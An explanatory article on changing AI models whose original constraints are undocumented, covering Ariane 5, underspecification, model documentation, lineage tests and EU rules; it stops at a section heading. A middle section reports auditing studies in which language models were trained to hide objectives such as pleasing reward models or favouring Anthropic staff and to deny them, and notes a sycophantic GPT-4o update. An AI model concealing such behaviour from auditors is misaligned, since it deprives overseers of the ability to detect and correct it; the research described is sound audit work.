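# Modifying AI models whose original design constraints are undocumented

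## What an undocumented design constraint is

Organisations often have to change the AI models they use. A company may train a model further on its own documents, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or replace it when the supplier withdraws it. The people making these changes often did not build the model, and the records they inherit may leave out much of what it depends on and what depends on it. Engineers met the same problem in ordinary software decades earlier, and one of the most thoroughly investigated cases is the loss of a rocket.

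### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a guidance unit that the project had carried over from Ariane 4 with almost no change to its software.

The unit, an inertial reference system, measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine in its software aligned the sensors before launch. To do this, it calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Some 37 seconds into the sequence, the number exceeded the limit, the conversion caused an error, and the unit shut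 down its processor, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The developers had foreseen this type of error and identified seven variables that could trigger it. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that the three either had physical limits or stayed well within a safe margin. This was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4, whose early trajectory could not push it past the limit. But the source code contained no reference to this reasoning, and the volume of project documents hid it from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory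 out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. According to the board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

The alignment routine served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because earlier Ariane models needed a quick way to restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, a feature that launch crews had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature because its launch procedure was different. The project kept the routine for commonality, and the board presumed this was because engineers considered it unwise to change software that worked. The project therefore preserved a condition that no longer mattered while breaking another in the same code that still did.

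A design constraint is a condition that engineers built a system to satisfy or to rely on, such as a range of inputs, an output format or a behaviour it must keep. It is undocumented when the person changing the system cannot find it written down. It may never have been recorded, the record may have been lost, or nobody may ever have known of it. The limit on Ariane's horizontal velocity is a fairly mild case, since several organisations had discussed and agreed on it. Lions and his board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in its flight software and give the documents that justify the code the same attention as the code. This is good advice where somebody once knew of the assumption, but with trained models often nobody did.

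### How a trained model comes about

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, divide the process into a sample of training data, an engine that learns from the sample, and the resulting model. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changing them changes its output for a given input.

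Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a model *m* that should return *y* for an input *x*, a common choice is the average of (*y* − *m*(*x*))² over the training examples. The engine calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight increase in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many times. The designers choose the data, the loss and the general shape of the function, but not the value of any particular weight.

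Language models are usually trained more than once. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further for behaviour, using examples of good answers and ratings of which of two answers is better. This later training makes the text predictor follow instructions and decline certain requests. People use the trained model by giving it a prompt, the text it responds to, which affects the output without altering any weights.

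A modification is any change to a model, or its replacement with another model. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters that engineers can later remove. A weight edit is a computed change made directly to some of the weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. Compression makes a model smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Migration means moving an application to another model, or moving the same model to different software or hardware.

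### Five kinds of constraint

Conventions about inputs and outputs most closely resemble the Ariane fault. A chat model works as intended only if the surrounding software marks the beginning and end of each speaker's turn the way the training data did. Outputs have conventions too. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper from Google by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, criticizes such systems for passing around plain numbers with nothing attached. A program that receives the value 0.7 cannot determine from the number whether it is a probability, a threshold or something else, or which model produced it.

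Assumptions about the data are harder to see, because the training process can introduce them without anyone intending it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous, and the ink appeared in the training photographs, where it did help to predict the diagnosis. If a clinic uses the model before a doctor has marked the skin, the ink is absent and the assumption fails.

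Developers deliberately train some behaviour into a model. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon because its developers rewarded refusals during training. The developers knew about this constraint, and they may have recorded it in the training examples or in the instructions to the people who rated the answers. But a team that receives only the model's weights has neither, and may weaken the refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose.

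Other behaviour is accidental but becomes a constraint because people rely on it. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright of Google. Given enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever the documentation promised. That includes bugs, according to the engineer Addy Osmani, who is quoted in Willison (2026) as saying that somebody is "automating your quirks". In machine learning, the user may be another model. Sculley and colleagues describe an input signal with a consistent error in its scale. A model trained on that signal has probably adjusted to the error, so it gets worse when the signal's owners silently correct it. Mikkonen, Nurminen and colleagues, in *Is Machine Learning Software Just Software*, raise the same worry about any chain of models in which later models have learned to cope with earlier models' mistakes.

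A model's owner often cannot list what relies on it. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that read a model's predictions, perhaps from a log file, without the owner's knowledge. Access restrictions prevent this, but only if somebody set them up beforehand.

The remaining kind is behaviour that neither the data nor the designers determined. Ordinary software has no close equivalent. Nobody designed this kind of behaviour or the accidental kind, so "design" is a loose word for both, but changing the model can still break either.

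### Underspecification

Developers normally judge a model by its average loss on examples held back from training, drawn at random from the same source. Usually, many different settings of the weights would score about equally well on this test. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return any of a large set of such models, which they write as *F*\*. These models may still behave differently on other kinds of input. The process has no basis for selecting one over another, so arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights, determine which one it returns.

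A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Data from those weeks determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, then β = 0.3 with *D* = 5 and β = 0.2 with *D* = 10 both fit perfectly. The authors fitted such a model to simulated early data and found that equally good fits could predict peaks of infection that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value for *D*.

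To find out whether large networks behave the same way, the group trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices in training. The researchers also fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, BiT, 30 times from the same starting weights, varying only the seed and how they set the initial values for fine-tuning. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photos, on the same photos with the most severe level of artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

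| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures. On pixelated ones, the spread in scores among the ResNet-50 copies was more than twenty times as wide, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on damaged ones. The spread was much smaller for brightness changes and ObjectNet, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the condition.

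Copies with almost equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures also gave different answers. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of those pictures on average, and to 51% of ObjectNet pictures. For BiT the figures were 6% and 25%. An organisation that replaced one ResNet-50 copy with another would therefore see about one label in six change on ordinary pictures, with almost no change in its headline score.

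D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models closer to practical use. Ten versions of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random initial values at the fine-tuning stage. Their scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, producing 100 models for judging how similar two sentences are. The models' agreement with human judgments stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but how strongly they linked occupations with gender varied far more. The correlation between those links and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

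The evidence from skin-condition classifiers is weaker. Their accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall, but small samples could explain this for all except one type. The experiments are also from 2020, and the BERT model had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so they do not measure how large the effect is in a present-day language model. They still show that scale and pretraining did not remove the effect, since it persisted in BiT, and that a new round of fine-tuning is enough to cause it.

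The cause of an undocumented constraint affects whether a maintainer can find it. A model that relies on surgical ink does so because the ink is useful in the training data, so a second model trained on the same data would tend to rely on it too, and someone who studied the data closely could discover this. If a model works well with an unfamiliar camera because its random seed happened to be a good one, studying the data or the design documents will not reveal it. Users of that camera may still depend on this performance, and the next fine-tuning run may remove it without changing the standard test score.

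### Why a model is harder to change than old code

The Ariane investigators could read the program and find the faulty conversion. They could also see that neighbouring conversions were protected, which hinted that someone had made a decision. Somebody investigating a model lacks these advantages, because a file of weights has no comments, variable names, or lines that correspond to single decisions. Termine and colleagues give two technical reasons why a model is harder to read. A modern network works with too many quantities at once for anyone to draw, and it transforms them in ways that do not reduce to a weighted sum. A straight-line formula that relates age to cancer risk, by contrast, has one slope, and a reader can see what the slope means.

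Faults are also hard to locate. Mikkonen and colleagues point out that when a learned component gives a bad result, the cause may be the data as a whole, the choice of model or both, so much of the work is trial and error. Retraining adds uncertainty, since merely swapping the order of two training examples can alter the resulting behaviour. And the range of possible inputs is so vast that no test suite can cover a model the way engineers try to cover a conventional module.

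Behaviours also share weights. The same weights help answer a question about tax law and one about cooking, so adjusting them for the first can affect the second. Sculley and colleagues made a related point about whole systems, which they called the CACE principle ("Changing Anything Changes Everything"). If the values of one input shift, a retrained model may use all its other inputs differently. Adding or removing an input has similar effects, as does changing the data selection or training settings.

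Suppose a model predicts sales from two inputs that have always been equal, as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Any pair of weights with the right sum fits the past data perfectly, and training may settle on half each. If someone later stops supplying the first input and the system fills in zeros, the prediction drops by half, although the second input still carries all the information. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company keeps both old and new product numbers as inputs to ease a transition. A year later, an engineer deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, not knowing that the model still relies on them for some products. Compilers and linkers can trace dependencies in ordinary code, but Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing data dependencies were far less common.

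Software engineers usually divide a system into parts with clear boundaries so that a change in one doesn't affect the others, but this works less well with AI models. If several models vote on an answer, improving one can make the combined result worse, because its remaining errors may now coincide with those of the others. If one model corrects the output of another, engineers can reach a point where improving either makes the whole system worse. "Everything" in the CACE principle is still an exaggeration, and the principle was offered as a lesson from experience, without measurements to support it. How far a given change spreads depends on the method of modification and has to be measured.

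### Knowledge that the builders never had

Documentation may not be enough even for ordinary programs. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued this in a 1984 lecture. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) held that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers acquire, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, meaning that programmers can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, justify why each piece is as it is, and see how best to fit in a new requirement.

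His main evidence was a compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated program, extensive design notes and access to the original authors. In several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, although the documents discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The authors saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers worked without this help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

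Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it goes on running, and that nobody can recover the theory from documents alone. He preferred that a new team discard the program's text and solve the problem afresh. His cases, which come from his own experience and colleagues' accounts, support the weaker claim that good documents did not prevent capable people from making bad modifications.

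The argument holds partly for trained models. The people who built a model know things that rarely reach the documentation, such as why they left out a source of data or what complaint led them to reward shorter answers. When they leave, this knowledge is lost, as Naur feared. But they cannot justify the model's individual parts, such as the value of a weight, because training set them. Termine and colleagues argue that scientists can even build a learned model with little theory of the phenomenon it predicts, although they need such theory to apply and interpret it. Users are more likely than builders to know about a model's accidental behaviour. No one ever had a theory of behaviour that depends on the random seed.

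This also undermines Naur's advice to start again. A new team that rewrites a program ends up with code it understands, but one that retrains a model from the same data gets another member of *F*\*, with the same test score and different unexamined behaviors. Newcomers are still at less of a disadvantage than Naur's second group was. The original developers would have to run the model to answer any question that the training left open, and their successors can do the same, provided they do it before they change anything. Software engineers do this with characterization tests, which record what a system does now rather than what it ought to do.

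## Finding out what the model was built to do

A maintainer who inherits a model can start testing it immediately, but will understand the results better after reading whatever records exist. It makes sense to do the easiest searches first. Reading the published documentation takes an hour or two, tracking down the original developers may take weeks, and a thorough audit can occupy a whole team.

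### Model cards and technical reports

Developers publish a model card with a model to describe its purpose, performance and limits. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the card is a text file with a header for structured details such as the licence. Large developers often publish a longer technical report as well. Both are good places to look for intended uses, supported languages, test scores and known weaknesses, but they include only constraints that the developers knew about and were willing to publish.

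Popular models nearly always have a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498. Estimates for the whole site conflict. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports cards for 67% of about two million models, with a median length of roughly 238 words, whereas *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% have no card. The first figure looks safer because *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that over 31% of the pretrained models available on the site in March 2025 had no card, which is close to the 33% implied by the first figure.

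A card may still omit what a maintainer needs. About three quarters of the 500 popular models had safety-specific fields, but Chae and colleagues found that these often held general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of how the model was tested or when it failed. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered, so a maintainer can't assume that a popular model is well documented. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% listed unsuitable uses, which are often the closest thing in a card to a list of design constraints.

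*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports only a weak link between the completeness of a model card and the model's performance, based on manual inspection of 500 cards and tests of the models. Re-measuring at least one published score is therefore worthwhile. It also checks the maintainer's own setup, because a score far below the published one often means the inputs are in the wrong form.

Commercial developers are often no more forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models and their own practices. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were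 unchanged. The 2025 index was still the current edition in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

Some individual indicators matter more to a maintainer than the overall average. Companies averaged 15% on the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight scored nothing. Six companies scored nothing on the indicators for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Only two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to reproduce their capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a published score may partly reflect memorised answers. All 13 published a change log, but six had no stated policy for numbering and retiring versions.

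IBM scored 95, so these gaps aren't inevitable. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. The index counts only public disclosure, so a paying customer may get more by asking.

Developers who release a model's weights for anyone to download often leave its training partly undocumented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues read the reports for ten of the most-downloaded open language models. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section. Only OpenAI reported testing whether further training could undo its model's safeguards. The other developers may have run such tests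 without publishing them, but anyone fine-tuning one of their models has to start without the results.

### Configuration files, tokenizers and example code

The files that come with the weights are often more reliable than the model card, because software has to read them. A configuration file gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and the longest input the software will accept. If the number of layers is wrong, the weights usually fail to load. Separate files define the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The model was trained on those particular numbers, so a different tokenizer usually turns its output into nonsense. For a chat model, the tokenizer files usually include the template that marks each speaker's turn.

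Settings that can be wrong without stopping the model from loading deserve less trust. The maximum input length, for example, may be far longer than the texts the model handles well. An engineer may have chosen the default randomness for word selection carefully or copied it from another project, and the files don't include the reason for the value.

Example code reveals some undocumented constraints because it shows how the developers prepared inputs. Some image-handling programs store colours in the order red, green, blue, and others in the order blue, green, red. A model trained on one order still produces an answer when it receives the other, with no error message, but the answer is more likely to be wrong. A line of example code that swaps red and blue may be the only record of the order the model needs.

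Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed people who debug and maintain these models. Interviewees described badly formed input as one of the most common causes of failure, and they often checked the dimensions of the data by hand at each stage. Their tools could help them detect a problem but seldom helped them find its cause, so some resorted to printing intermediate values. The study is preliminary. Its recruitment survey received 228 replies, but Zohra and Johnson interviewed only four people, all academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience.

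Jiang and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in a larger case study, *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2024). They used defect reports and interviews to study engineers who re-implement and adapt published computer-vision models, and they list poor documentation of the original model among the main difficulties.

### Licence and lineage

A model's lineage is the chain of base models, datasets and modifications that produced it. A fine-tuned model inherits constraints from its parent, usually including the tokenizer, the turn format and many of the refusals, so a maintainer who can identify the parent can use the parent's documentation too.

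The licence sets out what the maintainer may do with the model, and it sometimes identifies the parent. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of another model, carry the licence terms of their base models as well as the permissive open-source MIT licence. Of the 500 popular models, 85% had an explicit licence. Separate licence files are much rarer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found none for 93% of 6,664 models. The two figures are compatible because a developer can declare a licence in the card's header without including its text.

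Developers often do not declare which models or data they built on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* initially collected 1.92 million Hugging Face models, of which 29.6% had a tag naming a base model and 7.1% had one naming training datasets. An earlier study of 63,000 models, cited in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities*, found that almost the same share, 30.2%, named a base model. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. But only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which models theirs was derived from, although all 13 certainly know.

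Tags also miss some kinds of influence. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, or to rate its answers during training. Chae and colleagues found that model cards rarely disclose this in any standard form, and called the result a "hidden heritage problem". For example, a model that declines medical questions in an oddly specific way may have learned to do so from the answers of a commercial model that appears nowhere in its records. A maintainer would then find no trace of the behavior in the declared base model.

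### Testing for an undeclared parent

If nobody has declared a model's parent, its weights may still help identify it. A shared tokenizer is weak evidence, because unrelated models often use the same popular one. Statistical tests give stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues review several, including tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Nikolic and colleagues of whether two models were trained independently.

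One of the tests by Zhu and colleagues relies on the units within a layer of a neural network having no natural order. If an engineer swaps two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the network computes exactly the same function. When two models start from different random weights, there is no reason to expect unit 7 in one to resemble unit 7 in the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly and keeps the order, so unit 7 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 7 in its parent.

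The tester calculates how similar the corresponding units of the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model at random and repeats the calculation, say 99 times. If the models are independent, the original order is as arbitrary as the 99 shuffles, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. More generally, if *k* out of *T* shuffles score at least as high as the original order, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *T*). This is the probability of a match at least this good between unrelated models. A small value is evidence of common ancestry, but it doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

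A maintainer without access to the weights can compare outputs instead, as Nikolic and colleagues do. The maintainer gives both models the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next word. Any two competent models will agree on easy prompts, so the maintainer also needs to measure agreement with models known to be unrelated. Only agreement well above that baseline suggests that the two models are related.

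Testing many candidates raises the chance of a false match. With a threshold of 1% and 20 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Dividing the threshold by the number of candidates corrects for this, but the resulting 0.05% threshold requires at least 1,999 shuffles per pair. One maintainer with a short list of candidates can manage that. Charting all of Hugging Face this way is beyond current methods, according to Casper and colleagues.

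They also list cases that existing tests handle badly. Most tests are designed for models with a single parent, so they work poorly on models made by merging several others. They also work poorly on distilled models whose architecture differs from the original's. Someone can hide a model's origin from the simple weight test by shuffling the units before release. Developers can embed a watermark, a hidden signature that identifies their model, but common modifications such as compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Even a correct match identifies only the parent, so the maintainer still doesn't know what the later training was for.

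### Incident reports and the original developers

Reports of past failures are a good source because they often describe constraints that people discovered by breaking them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anyone modifying a similar model can learn from this that an ordinary update can make a model agree with its users too readily.

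Inside an organisation, the equivalent records are support tickets, bug reports and scattered pieces of surrounding code. A line that strips a stray quotation mark from every answer shows that the model used to add one and that somebody wrote code to handle it. People report only what goes wrong, so tickets and bug reports leave out the correct behaviour that other software depends on, such as returning dates in the format the payroll program expects.

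The original developers can explain choices that left no trace in the files, as the compiler's developers did in Naur's example. One of Zohra and Johnson's interviewees described a model that was especially poor at recognising names that sounded like they came from a certain ethnic group. The interviewee found more datasets with many such names and retrained the model. If nobody wrote this down, a successor who retrains on the original dataset will undo the fix, and overall accuracy may barely change.

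It is useful to ask developers what they fixed late in the project, which data they rejected and which complaints led them to change the training. Developers can't help with behaviour that depended on the random seed.

### Searching the model for hidden behaviour

When there are no more records to consult, the maintainer has to test the model itself. Most research on searching for unknown behaviour comes from AI safety, where researchers train a model to behave in a particular way and see whether auditors who haven't been told about the behaviour can find it.

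Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one such exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to give answers that would supposedly get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One invented example was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it spoiled the dish. They then trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team failed to find it and could only send prompts and read the answers.

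The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it covers only four teams and one model. It also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, which included documents describing the supposed preferences. People who download an open model usually get only the weights.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives a better idea of success rates. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving purely positive feedback to Anthropic employees, appear only in particular circumstances. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They then trained every version, by one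 of two methods, not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

The auditor was an AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write about 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then had to make ten guesses at the implanted behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched that behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools.

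| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
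| Adjusting the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Using a wide variety of prompts made the biggest difference. The three techniques that worked best were no better than ordinary chat when the auditor had to write its own prompts, but all three improved by more than 15 points when a helper model supplied a wide range of prompts. None of the three requires access to the weights, but they require control over the exact text the model receives, which some hosted services don't allow.

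Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings helped less. With five such tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on invented documents with the weaker concealment training. It barely changed for models trained on example conversations and fell for models with the stronger concealment training. These results and the Anthropic exercise make it plausible that the training data was more useful to the successful teams than the weights, though neither study tested that directly.

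How a model acquired its behaviour also mattered. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A maintainer seldom knows which group an inherited model resembles.

Some audits failed although the auditor had the evidence. One model became much more excitable as a conversation went on, and the summaries from Petri described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery. In other cases, a tool helped the auditor find the behaviour. Auditors identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, and in 8 of 16 using a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable topics. The tool helped because the topics included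 AI governance, and the auditor then asked about it.

These success rates don't transfer directly to ordinary maintenance. The auditors had an easier job because they knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that arises more diffusely. Other differences could make maintenance easier than these audits. A typical model hasn't been trained to deny habits such as preferring a particular date format, and a more capable auditor than Haiku would probably do better. The finding most likely to last is that different methods find different behaviours. With ordinary chat, auditors identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41.

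### Why a failed search proves little

Some behaviour is too rare to turn up in a modest number of tests. If it appears for one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs about 30,000 inputs, and must also recognise it among the ordinary answers. These figures also hold only if the sample covers the circumstances in which the behaviour occurs. For example, requests collected in June won't show how a model handles a form that customers submit only in January.

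The audit results show how little a single failure should change anyone's mind. Suppose a maintainer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour. The maintainer uses an auditor that finds such behaviour 35.5% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.5 × 0.645) / (0.5 × 0.645 + 0.5) ≈ 39%.

With the best tool in the table, at 58%, it falls to about 30%. For a model like those in the hardest group, where the average was 22.2%, it stays at about 44%.

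When an audit finds nothing, changing the method is usually more useful than repeating it, because repeated runs of the same auditor share the same blind spots. Ten failed runs are therefore weaker evidence that nothing is hidden than ten independent failures would be. Auditors using ordinary chat rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. Making the model write the user's next message exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on two of the models, because the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

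Better auditors still can't find everything, because part of a constraint may lie outside the model. For example, a test can show that every answer ends with a full stop, but not whether a developer wanted this or whether another program uses the full stop to detect that the answer is complete.

### What European law requires developers to pass on

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the EU market to provide some of the missing documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The documentation must allow those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must cover at least the intended tasks, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the software needed, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data.

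This covers input and output conventions fairly well and covers assumptions about data in outline. It does not require a detailed account of trained behaviour, and no provider could list the accidental behaviour that users have come to rely on.

The Act also exempts many open models from this duty. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, it need not supply the rest of the list, although it must still publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A maintainer who downloads a smaller open model may therefore have little more information about it than before the Act.

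A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set the dividing line at one third of the computation used to train the original. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

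- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Threshold for a modifier: one third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The fine-tuning uses one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and the company would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines is instead one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower of these is about 14,000 times what this fine-tuning uses.

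Almost all ordinary fine-tuning therefore falls below the threshold, and these rules don't require the company that does it to document the change for the next user. The threshold is based on computation, which is easy to count but a poor guide to the effect on behaviour. Even well-meant fine-tuning on a small dataset can weaken a model's refusals. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, including any new training data.

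There is little evidence yet on how much the rules have improved disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models scored slightly higher than the others. Most of the difference came from information about matters such as usage policies, which is of limited use for reconstructing a model's assumptions. The scoring also took place in 2025, before the Commission's powers to enforce the duties, including through fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

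## Recording what the model does before changing it

Documents rarely cover accidental behaviour, so a maintainer has to record it from the running model before changing anything.

### Characterization tests in ordinary code

An ordinary software test checks whether a program does what it should. Programmers who inherit old code often don't know what it should do, so they can't write such tests. In *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, Michael Feathers (2002) proposed treating the code's existing behaviour as correct for the time being. Characterization tests check whether the code still behaves that way.

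In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers demonstrates the method on a short function that seems to strip web-page tags from text. The programmer starts with a test that is almost certain to fail. In Python, it would look like this:

```python
def test_x():
    assert format_text("plain text") is None
```

The test fails, and the error message gives the real result, "plain text". The programmer copies this result into the test and replaces the placeholder name with a description:

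```python
def test_leaves_untagged_text_alone():
    assert format_text("plain text") == "plain text"
```

The programmer then tries other inputs, some of which give odd results. Given "5 < 7", Feathers's function returns only "5 ", because it treats the less-than sign as the start of a tag and discards the rest. He advises keeping a test for such behaviour until somebody establishes that it is a bug. As a beginner, he once fixed a bug, and users who had relied on it complained. He concluded that a system in use becomes, in a way, its own specification.

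The structure of ordinary code lets a few tests protect a lot of it. Untagged text always follows the same path through the function, so a test on "plain text" is good evidence of how the function handles any other untagged sentence. Feathers also recommends looking for an "inflection point", a narrow interface through which every effect of a change must pass. In his video shop example, the pricing code affects the rest of the program only through the part that represents a customer, so thorough tests of that part also cover the pricing code.

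### What breaks when the system is a model

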